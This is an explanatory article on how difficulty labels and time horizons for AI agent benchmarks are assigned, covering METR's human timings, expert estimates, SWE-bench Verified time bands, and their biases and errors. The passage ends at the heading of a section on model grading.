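# How the difficulty of AI agent tasks is labelled, and whether the labels drift

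## What a difficulty label is and how charts use it

A difficulty label is the number or category that an evaluator gives a task to show how hard it is. Many of the best-known charts of AI progress use these labels. For example, a chart might show scores on "hard" tasks rising from one model to the next, or how long a task the newest system can complete. The height of a point on such a chart depends partly on what the AI system did and partly on how somebody rated the tasks.

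An agent task is a piece of work that an AI system carries out in many steps with tools, and that ends in a verdict of solved or not solved. The system consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and feeds the results back. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of tasks and how long each takes a person. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about thirty times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours. A program checks the outcome, and if it returns a score instead of a pass or fail, the evaluators choose the threshold for solved. Since a model may succeed on one run and fail on the next, Kwa and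 colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task.

Labelling difficulty also requires a rule for what counts as one task. METR, the research non-profit where Kwa and colleagues did this work, wants each task to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task.

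### Why a success rate means little by itself

Whether a 58% success rate is impressive depends on the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in early 2025, solved 58% of one suite that Kwa and colleagues used, a collection of mostly software tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. It scored 100% on a second suite, made of single-step questions that a person answers within 30 seconds, and 4% on a third, made of eight-hour problems in machine learning research. Its average success rate is 54% if the three suites count equally, and 31% if the quick questions are left out.

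Some benchmark designers pick problems because current models fail them, which Kwa and colleagues count among the main weaknesses of existing benchmarks. A low score on such a benchmark partly reflects how the problems were chosen.

Comparisons over time are harder still, because people give better agents harder work. For example, an agent might solve 90% of short tasks and 30% of long ones. If long tasks make up a fifth of its work, its overall success rate is 78%. Its successor might solve 95% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, but if users trust it with more long tasks, so that they make up three fifths of its work, the overall rate falls to 62% even though the new agent is better at both kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, describes a similar shift, with the delegation of longer tasks becoming more common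 over time.

The remedy is to label the tasks before counting the successes. Some labels are tiers, which are categories in a set such as easy, medium and hard. Others are numbers, usually human time, which is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to complete the task without AI help. A baseline is a timed attempt by a person, made to measure human time. The person is normally skilled but new to the project. METR suggests thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours, which may be much longer than someone who already knows the code would need.

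A band of human times can serve as a difficulty tier. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, has four such bands, ranging from fixes that take under 15 minutes to those that take over four hours.

### Two kinds of chart

One kind of chart shows the success rate within each tier over time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has one, with separate lines for trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended work. If the line for the top tier rises, newer models succeed more often on whatever that tier contains. The rise shows that the models have improved only if top-tier tasks are about as hard at the end of the chart as at the beginning.

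The other kind of chart shows time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the time a human needs for tasks that a fitted curve predicts the system will complete at a given rate, usually 50%. The best-known published example is METR's chart, which plots each system's time horizon against its release date. In the original edition, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The labels supply the unit of the chart's vertical axis, so reading the chart requires trusting them to some degree.

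The time horizon measures task difficulty and does not depend on how long the agent runs, although people often take it for the length of time an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also does not cover everything a person can do in two hours. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ widely.

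### The curve behind the time horizon

To turn a record of successes and failures into a horizon, METR fits a curve for each AI system. The curve gives the probability p that the system completes a task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

The label is t, the task's human time, which the evaluators fix beforehand. The other two quantities, h and β, describe the AI system, and logistic regression finds the values that best match its results. The quantity h is the 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is large, the system is nearly certain to complete tasks somewhat shorter than h and nearly certain to fail at somewhat longer ones, whereas a small β gives a gradual decline.

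The same equation is easier to use in terms of odds, with log as the natural logarithm:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

OpenAI's o1, one of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, had a 50% horizon of about 39 minutes. If β is 1, the odds of success on a task a quarter as long, just under ten minutes, are four to one, or an 80% chance. The same calculation in reverse gives the horizon for any success rate p, which METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, writes as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1, close to the value assumed here.

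This formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so if evaluators doubled every human time in the suite, every horizon would double even though the AI systems had solved no more tasks.

The curve comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that testing professionals use to estimate test takers' ability and the difficulty of questions together from the results. Ability and difficulty are usually on a scale with no natural unit. Kwa and colleagues use the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, so ability comes out in minutes and hours, which makes the chart easy to understand. But because the fit doesn't adjust the labels, any error in the human times passes directly into the horizons.

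Each point on the curve is an average over many tasks, so it can hide large differences between them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks with human times between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks with similar labels were therefore not equally hard for it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, build this averaging into their definition. They define the success curve as the average success rate at each human time over tasks from a specified distribution, and the horizon as the human time at which the curve passes through the chosen rate. The same AI system can have a different horizon on a different distribution of tasks. They also point out that the fit does not use release dates. The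 exponential growth on METR's chart therefore comes from the data and is not assumed by the model.

### Four ways to set a label

Evaluators can time skilled workers on the task, counting only the successful attempts. They can ask experts to read the task and judge how long it would take or which difficulty tier it belongs in. They can have a language model, called a model grader, assign the label after reading the task or the record of a working session. Or they can compute difficulty from data on who solved which tasks. The simplest tool for this is the Rasch model, a form of item response theory that gives each task one difficulty number.

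A single chart may use more than one of these kinds of label. METR uses timings where it can for its suite of 228 tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks had no usable timing, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

### Three changes that look alike

Success in a chart's "hard" tier could rise from 40% to 55% in half a year even if the agent had not changed, though the natural explanation would be that agents got better.

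The tasks themselves may have changed. A clearer instruction or a repaired scoring program can make a task easier without changing its name or label.

Alternatively, the standard for calling a task hard may have changed. Suppose the hard tier starts with 100 tasks, and the agent solves 40 of them. Six months later, labellers add 60 tasks that they would previously have labelled medium, and the agent solves 48 of those. Its success rate on hard tasks rises from 40% to 55% (88 of 160) because the label now covers easier tasks, even though the tasks themselves haven't changed.

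Or the mix of tasks may have changed. Tiers are wide, so the tasks within one vary in difficulty. For example, if half of the hard tasks take people four hours and the agent solves 70% of them, while the other half take two days and it solves 10%, its success rate in the tier is 40%. If the four-hour tasks then grow to three quarters of the tier, the rate rises to 55%, even though no task has changed and each would get the same label as before.

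Only the change of standard is label drift in the strict sense, which is a change over time in the label that the same task would receive. Evaluators can deal with altered tasks by keeping the old versions and running those. They can deal with a changed mix of tasks by weighting the results back to a fixed mix, provided that the labels are fine enough to distinguish four-hour tasks from two-day ones. Neither fix works against label drift, because the weighting itself depends on the labels. To detect drift, evaluators have to relabel old, unaltered tasks by the current method.

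In practice, the three changes tend to happen together. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January, it gave 27 tasks a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. It also added 73 tasks and removed 15. The 13 tasks that got only a new human time fit the strict sense of label drift, although a one-off public correction is a mild case. METR re-estimated 14 models on the revised suite, so those models share one set of labels, but it kept the old estimates for three models from before 2023. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 was 131 days on the revised suite, compared with 165 on the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would be a change of mix.

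The mix of tasks in charts built on everyday use can change at any time, because users decide what goes into them. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the success rates in its chart in the short term. Evaluators choose the tasks in a fixed suite, but they have to change the mix as agents improve, because a suite that the best agents can almost fully complete no longer measures the differences between them. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times than those in the original suite.

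## The case for timing people

The simplest argument for using human time as the difficulty label is that everyone knows what an hour is, so even an outsider gets some feel for what a score means. Kwa and colleagues estimate, for example, that the shortest tasks that could stand alone as economically relevant projects take about an hour. They also wanted one scale for GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about six years apart, and no single benchmark could provide it. Questions that GPT-2 sometimes gets right are trivial for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-2 scores zero on anything hard enough to challenge the later model. Human time measures a one-second question and a 30-hour project in the same unit, so the researchers could put three separately built task suites on one scale.

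Evaluators can also set human-time labels without looking at any AI result, a less obvious advantage but a more important one for a chart that runs over years. Kwa and colleagues drafted 71 questions for their suite of very short tasks before running any model on them, and then dropped the five that more than one person had failed. They had no chance to favour questions that current models happened to get wrong. In ordinary item response theory, the difficulties come from the agents' results, so adding a new agent can shift the scores of agents already there. With human time as the label, METR computes each agent's horizon separately, so the results of a model released in 2026 can't change the horizon of one released in 2023.

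Evaluators can also check a timing by repeating it. If somebody doubts that a task takes four hours, METR can hire another engineer and time them, whereas a third opinion may not settle a disagreement between two experts about whether a task is hard. The new timing will still depend on the engineer and the rules they work under.

### How METR runs a timing

METR hires contractors who work professionally in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work on the same software platform as the AI agents and, according to METR, generally get the same instructions and tools. METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible, and pays bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than the other people who attempt it.

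METR records the screens and audio of the people it times, and reviewers check the recordings for cheating. Attempts that used a forbidden AI tool don't count. That rule will matter more as programmers come to rely on AI.

Kwa and colleagues based the original study on more than 800 attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours in all. People nearly always succeeded on the very short questions (236 of 249 attempts) and succeeded about half the time on the two suites of longer tasks (286 of 558).

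Timing works differently in each suite. In HCAST, the main collection of software tasks, the time a contractor takes to reach a target score goes into the label. The machine learning research problems come from RE-Bench, where contractors had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. Every RE-Bench problem is therefore labelled as eight hours, which is a time budget and not a measured duration. The researchers averaged the scores of people who had spent between seven and nine hours, and an AI agent has to match that average to count as successful. Contractors were free to use AI tools on these problems, so that threshold may be somewhat too high.

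METR needed another way to time the one-step questions, because its usual set-up adds seconds or even tens of seconds of overhead, too much for a question that takes two seconds. METR's own employees answered these questions in a web app built for the purpose. The timer started after they had read the general instructions and stopped as soon as they chose an answer.

Overhead affects longer tasks too. Researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The difference between a five-minute label and a ten-minute one may therefore have little to do with the work itself. People also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves how to do things such as set up port forwarding, a way of redirecting network traffic. An AI agent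 has less need to look such things up, so part of the human time reflects a difficulty that the agent doesn't face.

### Combining several people's times

When more than one person completes a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of all n times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the arithmetic mean is two and a half.

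Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because most people finish in a fairly similar time and a few take much longer, so the logarithms of the times roughly follow a bell curve. The geometric mean is the average on that logarithmic scale, and one very slow person has less influence on it. They add that it predicts the performance of models better than the arithmetic mean does, so AI results had a small influence on the labels through the choice of formula. In a later note for METR on the limits of the method, Kwa estimated that the arithmetic mean would make the averages about 25% longer.

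### What happens to failed attempts

Failed attempts don't enter the label. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, after three and four hours, and the other two give up after eight. METR's rule gives a label of about three and a half hours. But the two who gave up are evidence that the task can take more than eight hours. Survival analysis, a family of methods that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, would count each of their times as more than eight hours. Even if both had been about to finish when they stopped, the geometric mean of all four times would be about five and a quarter hours.

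Kwa and colleagues left the failures out partly because they would have needed many more attempts to estimate how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent. They also thought many failures had little to do with the task. Some contractors lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme encouraged contractors who were stuck to guess quickly or move on to another task, since they could expect to earn more that way.

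The researchers accept that dropping failed attempts makes the labels too short. The problem is worst for long tasks, where the success rate is often below half, so they have less confidence in those labels. Labels that are too short make AI systems look weaker than they are, so this bias isn't evidence that METR exaggerates progress. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

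Kwa and colleagues also computed a time horizon for the contractors, in the same way as for the AI systems. It was about an hour and a half, even though METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low, again because of the pay scheme, and they're probably right that a person with a stronger reason to persist would do better. Still, an AI system with a two-hour horizon isn't simply equivalent to a person with two hours to spend, because the label comes from the people who succeeded, and others with the same amount of time would have failed.

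### Whose time counts

METR's contractors are good but not exceptional. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, and a suite timed on them would have shorter time labels throughout.

Familiarity with the code makes a much larger difference than the choice of averaging formula. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt five real issues from one of METR's own software projects and compared their times with those of the project's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and they often didn't know the project's tools and techniques. One issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another required only simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half.

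The researchers gave the same issues to three AI models from 2024. The models did roughly as well as METR's main suites would predict if the contractors' times are the labels, but surprisingly badly if the maintainers' times are. In 30 runs, none of them fully completed the comment-writing job that a maintainer did in five minutes. A handful of issues from a single project can't establish the exact ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times, but they show that how long a task takes depends on who does it, and METR's numbers are times for a competent newcomer.

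METR acknowledges that its times probably overestimate how long the work would take a professional who knew the project. It argues that the gap should be smaller for the tasks in the suite, which are designed to need little background knowledge, unlike the issues from its own project. Dropping failures biases the times in the opposite direction, but nobody has shown that the two biases cancel out.

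Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark that Zhang, Perry and colleagues published in 2024, uses a different kind of human time. Its 40 tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into specially prepared systems to find a hidden piece of text. Each task is labelled with its first-solve time, which is how long it took for any team to solve it. These times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The evaluators didn't have to hire anyone, because the competitions had already produced the times. Competitors also want to win, so there is less reason to worry that they gave up because another job paid better.

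The drawback is that a first-solve time measures the fastest team, not a typical one. By a rough calculation, if teams' times varied as much as those of METR's contractors, the fastest of ten teams would need about a third of the typical time and the fastest of 100 about a seventh, so the same problem would get a shorter label in a bigger contest. The times are also for teams, whose members can divide the work or spend part of the contest on other problems. A problem with a first-solve time of one hour is probably a good deal harder than a one-hour task on METR's scale, and a chart that put both on the same axis would need to convert between them.

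### Where estimates replace timings

METR uses a researcher's estimate of the human time when nobody has attempted a task under the proper conditions, or when everyone who attempted it failed. The researcher sometimes consults an expert, and can also look at timings for similar tasks or at how long a tester took to check that the task worked. In the original study, every task had at least one human success, but many of these came from METR's own staff or from attempts that didn't follow the timing rules.

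The share of tasks labelled with estimates has grown from 21 of the 169 tasks in Kwa and colleagues' count, or about 12%, to 29% in the current suite. Most of the longest tasks have estimates. In the enlarged suite that METR introduced in January 2026, 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have an estimate instead of a timing. These tasks separate the best AI systems from each other, so the newest points on the chart depend much less on human timings than the older ones do.

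The amount of skilled work required explains much of this. Timing each of 50 32-hour tasks twice would take 3,200 hours, even if every attempt succeeded. That is more than all the attempts behind the original study combined. People often fail at long tasks, so the real total would be higher.

Some tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues require judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one task, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Timing a person on work like this is harder than timing a bug fix, because somebody has to decide how good the result must be to count as finished.

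### How large the errors are

Barry, a researcher at METR, measured the error in both timings and estimates for METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. The analysis treats each person's time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. Nobody knows the true length, so for tasks that several people had completed, Barry used the geometric mean of their times instead and measured how widely the individual times varied around it. To judge the estimates, Barry compared those that researchers had made before anyone was timed on a task with the times recorded later.

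About 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. For a two-hour task, most single timings would be between 40 minutes and six hours, and most estimates between half an hour and eight hours. Averaging four successful attempts narrows the factor of three to about 1.65, but METR has only a few timings for most tasks and none for many of the longest.

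Labelling errors in opposite directions don't cancel out at the top of the scale, even over a whole suite. A 20-hour label could belong to a ten-hour task that a slow person attempted or to a 40-hour task that a fast person attempted. The suite has no labels above 30 hours, so it probably contains more ten-hour tasks than 40-hour ones, and a 20-hour label is more likely to be too long than too short. An AI system that solves tasks with overlong labels gets credit for longer work than it has done, so its 50% horizon comes out too high. Its 80% horizon tends to come out too low, because that measure is more sensitive to unexpected failures on long tasks with short labels.

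Barry estimated the size of the effect in two ways. One was to lower every label above eight hours to eight, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some of those horizons were still above eight hours, so they aren't just the product of a few greatly exaggerated labels.

The other was a statistical technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can take the errors out of the labels, but anyone can add more and watch what happens. Barry multiplied the labels by further random factors, with a wider spread for estimates than for timings and a narrower one where several people had completed the task. The one-step questions stayed as they were. For each level of added noise, Barry made 200 altered copies of the data and calculated the horizons again. The next step was to fit a curve to the results:

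H(λ) = H(0) × exp(bλ)

Here λ is the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the noise already in the labels. H(0) is the horizon calculated from the actual labels, and b describes how quickly the horizon grows as λ increases. Setting λ to −1 amounts to removing the original noise, so the corrected horizon is H(0) × exp(−b).

The strongest model on METR's chart at the time was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. The correction reduced this by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes. On the tasks that METR keeps private, it reduced the model's horizon by 26%, from 7 hours and 11 minutes to 5 hours and 20 minutes. The horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed, presumably because they were well within the suite's range, where labels that are too long and ones that are too short cancel out better.

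These corrected figures are rough, because the technique extends a curve into a region where there can't be any data and because the simulations disagreed widely. Adding as much noise as the labels already contain sometimes left the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry thinks errors in the labels might be inflating the 50% horizons of the best models by enough to justify a cut of about 30%, but that anything from no cut to 60% is possible. One result does support the method. Barry applied it to four versions of the success curve whose horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 had differed by more than three hours, and the corrected horizons all lay between six hours 49 minutes and seven hours 51 minutes.

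METR's published confidence intervals don't include errors in the labels. They are already wide, often a factor of two in each direction, mainly because a different selection of tasks would give a different horizon. Barry considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

### METR's defence of the trend

In the same note for METR, Kwa replies to most of these objections that the exact horizon of any one model was never the main result. Kwa concedes that different conventions for human time could move horizons by more than 25%, but says that applying one convention consistently mattered most. If every label is off by the same proportion, the rate of growth doesn't change.

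The original trend also barely changed when Kwa and colleagues added random noise to the labels. This is compatible with Barry's finding, because the models in the original study were further from the top of the scale.

An error that grows with task length is a bigger problem, since it would stretch or compress the trend. Kwa responds that the labels span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the shortest labels were right and the longest were twice as long as they should be, the trend would contain about one doubling too many out of 13.

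This works for the trend since 2019 but not so well for shorter periods. One spurious doubling is a small part of 13, but it would be a large part of the three or four that a fast year might contain. Kwa reports an objection from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that most of the longer tasks have no timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for those tasks are consistently too high or too low.

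## The case for asking experts

METR uses expert estimates when it has no usable timing, but many evaluators rely on them from the start, mainly because they're much cheaper than timing people. A developer can read a task and its solution in half an hour, even if the work would take a week.

SWE-bench Verified gives an idea of how much time is saved by asking experts to rate tasks instead of timing people on them. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers spent about 2,265 hours labelling tasks for the benchmark. They rated 1,699 tasks three times each, which works out at about 27 minutes per rating, including questions about whether the task was fair. METR's original timings took slightly longer in total but covered fewer than 170 tasks.

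Asking experts to estimate a task's difficulty saves time when the task is long. For short tasks, reading the description may take longer than doing the work, and the raters thought many of the bugs would take less than 15 minutes to fix.

Experts can also label tasks that nobody has timed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calculated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, several of which had no timings. One of these was a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions in three hours. Kwa, who had taken the contest four times, estimated how long each question should take by assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. The method is crude, but it let METR compare mathematics with software with almost no work.

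### What a stopwatch misses

Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, prefers a task that takes 30 minutes because the agent is struggling with the problem to one that takes 30 minutes because software is compiling. Timing alone can't distinguish the two. Bercovich reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done by typing commands into a computer, and once wrote a task that required installing Windows XP inside a virtual machine. The installation alone takes 30 to 60 minutes, but the difficult part is preparing an installation disc that supplies every setting in advance, because the installer stops and waits for a click if one is missing. The time a person takes to complete this task would include the waiting, but an expert judging its difficulty could leave that out.

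Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that expert ratings add information about a task's difficulty beyond how long it takes humans. Two contractors and a researcher checked METR's longer tasks for 16 features that make work "messy", such as mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change while the agent works, and having no way to check an answer. Among tasks of similar length, AI models did worse on the messier ones. Kwa and colleagues caution that they chose the features partly because they expected models to struggle with them, so the ratings may work less well for much earlier or later models.

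### Time bands in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the best-known expert rating of agent tasks. OpenAI recruited 93 developers to rate tasks from 12 Python projects, mainly to find unfair ones, such as those with vague descriptions or tests that would reject a correct solution. It then selected 500 tasks for the benchmark.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* also asked raters to judge difficulty by estimating how long an experienced software engineer, with a few hours to get to know the code, would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write it. If the description was too vague, raters could assume that somebody had clarified it. They chose one of four time bands and explained their choice in writing.

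| Time band | Example in the instructions | Tasks among the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding some checks to a function | 196 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 259 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function or editing several files | 42 |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure problem that needs a lot of research and over 100 changed lines | 3 |

OpenAI reports 45 tasks that take more than an hour, and Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, count three that take more than four hours. OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could, but the top band is still too small to be useful on a chart, because solving one more task raises that band's success rate by 33 percentage points.

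When raters disagreed about fairness, OpenAI used the harshest of the three ratings, so a single developer could veto a task. Its announcement gives no rule for combining the raters' choices of time band. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a related benchmark with visual problems, used the same four bands and took the majority's choice, or the middle one if all three differed. Its raters labelled only 100 tasks and put 44% of them above one hour, compared with 22% for the original SWE-bench. Even this small sample suggested that the new benchmark's tasks take longer.

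OpenAI used the bands to check whether GPT-4o's success rate had risen from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on the new version simply because the new tasks were easier. If so, success within each band should have stayed about the same. It rose instead, most clearly in the two lowest bands, which suggests that removing impossible tasks contributed to the increase.

The time bands are still in use, although OpenAI no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models trained on its problems are more likely to solve them. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the band of each of the 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks in its experiments. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers several programming languages, used the same bands to sort its own tasks into difficulty tiers. Its hard tier includes every task above an hour, so a 90-minute fix and a two-day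 one get the same label.

### Steps, tools and two kinds of worker

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of questions for general AI assistants, has a more mechanical scheme. It sorts questions into three levels, using the number of steps and tools that the question writers needed as a guide. Level 1 questions generally take no more than five steps and at most one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. Level 3 questions have no limit on either.

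Two raters will probably agree more easily on a count of steps than on whether a question feels hard. But the count doesn't reflect how hard each step is or whether it depends on the one before. For terminal tasks, *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of operations a task requires from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing the next command. An agent can carry out many independent operations with a single script. Of the automatically generated tasks that a model solved, 94% could be completed within three turns. Depth also helped to predict difficulty after accounting for the number of operations. By the same reasoning, a GAIA question with eight dependent steps is probably harder than one with eight separate look-ups, but both would be Level 2.

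Terminal-Bench originally labelled each task easy, medium or hard and estimated how many minutes it would take an expert and a junior worker. *Terminal-Bench Task Design* describes a file for each task that contains the label and both estimates. For the simplest example, creating a text file with a greeting in it, both estimates are one minute.

The second estimate helps separate the knowledge a task requires from the amount of work. If an expert needs 20 minutes and a junior needs five hours, most of the difficulty is in knowing what to do. If the expert needs four hours and the junior needs five, there is just a lot to do. Harbor, the software framework behind newer versions of the benchmark, leaves this information to the task developer, and its sample file includes a difficulty tier but no time estimates.

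Researchers still use the tiers. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 for development and 53 for the final test, with a similar balance of difficulty in each group. This only requires the tiers to rank the tasks roughly correctly. Measuring a time horizon requires more accurate labels, because a task labelled as two hours has to take about that long.

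### How well experts predict difficulty

Researchers in educational testing have long studied this difference between order and level. They call each question an item and often measure its difficulty by the percentage of test takers who answer it correctly. In *The Improvement of Estimates of Test Difficulty*, Lorge and Kruglov (1953) compared judges' estimates for mathematics items with pupils' results. The judges ranked the items fairly well but predicted the percentages much less accurately.

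Knowing the test takers personally doesn't solve the problem. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on each item of a district-wide science test. The teachers made separate predictions for all their pupils and for those on the borderline of an acceptable standard. They were more accurate about the whole group, but not very accurate about either. Rating an agent task is even harder in one respect, because the "experienced engineer" in the question isn't a specific person.

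Impara and Plake were testing an assumption behind the Angoff method, a common way to set the pass mark of an exam. William Angoff described it in 1971. A panel of judges first agrees on what a borderline candidate knows, meaning someone who only just deserves to pass. Each judge then imagines a group of such candidates and estimates what proportion of them would get each item right. The organisers average the judges' estimates for each item and add up the averages:

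pass mark = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here p₁ is the average estimate for the first item, and n is the number of items. If the averages on a five-item test are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, a borderline candidate should get three items right, so the pass mark is three.

The method can give a reasonable pass mark even if the judges are wrong about individual items, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in the sum. Difficulty labels benefit less from this cancelling, since evaluators use each label to place one task in a tier or on a time scale.

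Organisers often let the judges discuss their estimates, show them how real candidates performed, and ask them to rate the items again. This usually brings the estimates closer to the data, but the judges may just be copying it. *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* (Clauser, Mee and colleagues, 2009) tested this with a medical licensing exam. Judges saw accurate results for some items and altered results for others, and they changed their estimates substantially in both cases.

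Evaluators who want to give feedback to people rating agent tasks should be careful about which results they show. If raters saw how long human workers took, they would base their labels more on human time. If they saw the success rates of current AI agents, they would base their labels more on how often those agents fail, and the labels would no longer be independent of the results on the chart.

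### Raters who know the solution

The most serious objection to expert ratings is that a problem looks easier once you know the answer. Bercovich warns that task authors can overlook how much their solutions depend on knowledge the agent doesn't have. An author who planted a fault in a system can write a solution that goes straight to it, but anyone else has to find it first. Authors may also have a reason to overstate the difficulty, since Terminal-Bench is meant to contain difficult tasks and calling a submission easy would do little to get it accepted.

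OpenAI's raters hadn't written the fixes, but they studied the correct fix and its tests before estimating how long each task would take. Finding a bug can take much longer than correcting it, and a rater who has just seen a five-line fix may think mainly about writing those five lines. Brand and Denain found that fixes change an average of five lines in the lowest time band, 14 in the second and 50 in the third. They treat this as support for the ratings, and longer fixes probably do take more time. But the raters could see the length of each fix, and their instructions mentioned the number of changed lines in one example, so the pattern isn't independent evidence that the estimates are right.

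Kwa and colleagues had people attempt six of the tasks. Four had been rated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two rated at one to four hours both took between two and three hours. The low estimates for short tasks fit the objection, but they could also be due to a difference in preparation. METR's workers were new to the projects, while the raters had imagined an engineer with a few hours of preparation. Half an hour spent getting to know the code would triple the time for a 15-minute task but add only a sixth to a three-hour one. Six tasks are too few to show which explanation is right.

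Psychological research also supports the objection. Hinds (1999), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would need for a complex task. The people with the most expertise made worse predictions, and techniques meant to stop them underestimating the time didn't help much. People with intermediate skill may be better judges. For agent tasks, that would favour raters who could do the work but don't do it every day, and count against asking a task's author.

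Defenders of expert ratings can reply that evaluators can train their raters. OpenAI's engineers carefully labelled 50 tasks themselves, used them to test everyone who wanted to become a rater, and gave each person detailed feedback. But training doesn't guarantee agreement. Oliva and colleagues had seven software researchers rate another 840 tasks by OpenAI's rules. The team practised for a week with daily meetings, then met at least weekly to discuss disagreements. Even so, their agreement on whether tasks were fair never reached the usual minimum for reliable ratings. They didn't report their agreement on difficulty.

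Averaging estimates from several raters reduces their independent errors but not the errors they share. About 80% of METR's estimates are within a factor of four of the correct value. If three raters made independent errors of that size, the geometric mean of their estimates would be within a factor of about 2.2 equally often. But if all three halve their estimates because they have seen the solution, the average will also be half what it should be.

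A better remedy for an error that the experts share is to time people on a sample of the tasks. Suppose an evaluator has experts' time estimates for 500 tasks and timings for 50 of them. If the timings are typically twice as long as the estimates, the evaluator can double the other 450 estimates, or correct short and long tasks differently if the sample shows a need for it. This method uses the experts' estimates to order the tasks, which they do better than judging actual times, and uses the timings to correct the scale. The sample has to include long tasks, and the correction will go out of date if the experts' standard changes.

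## The case for letting a model grade difficulty

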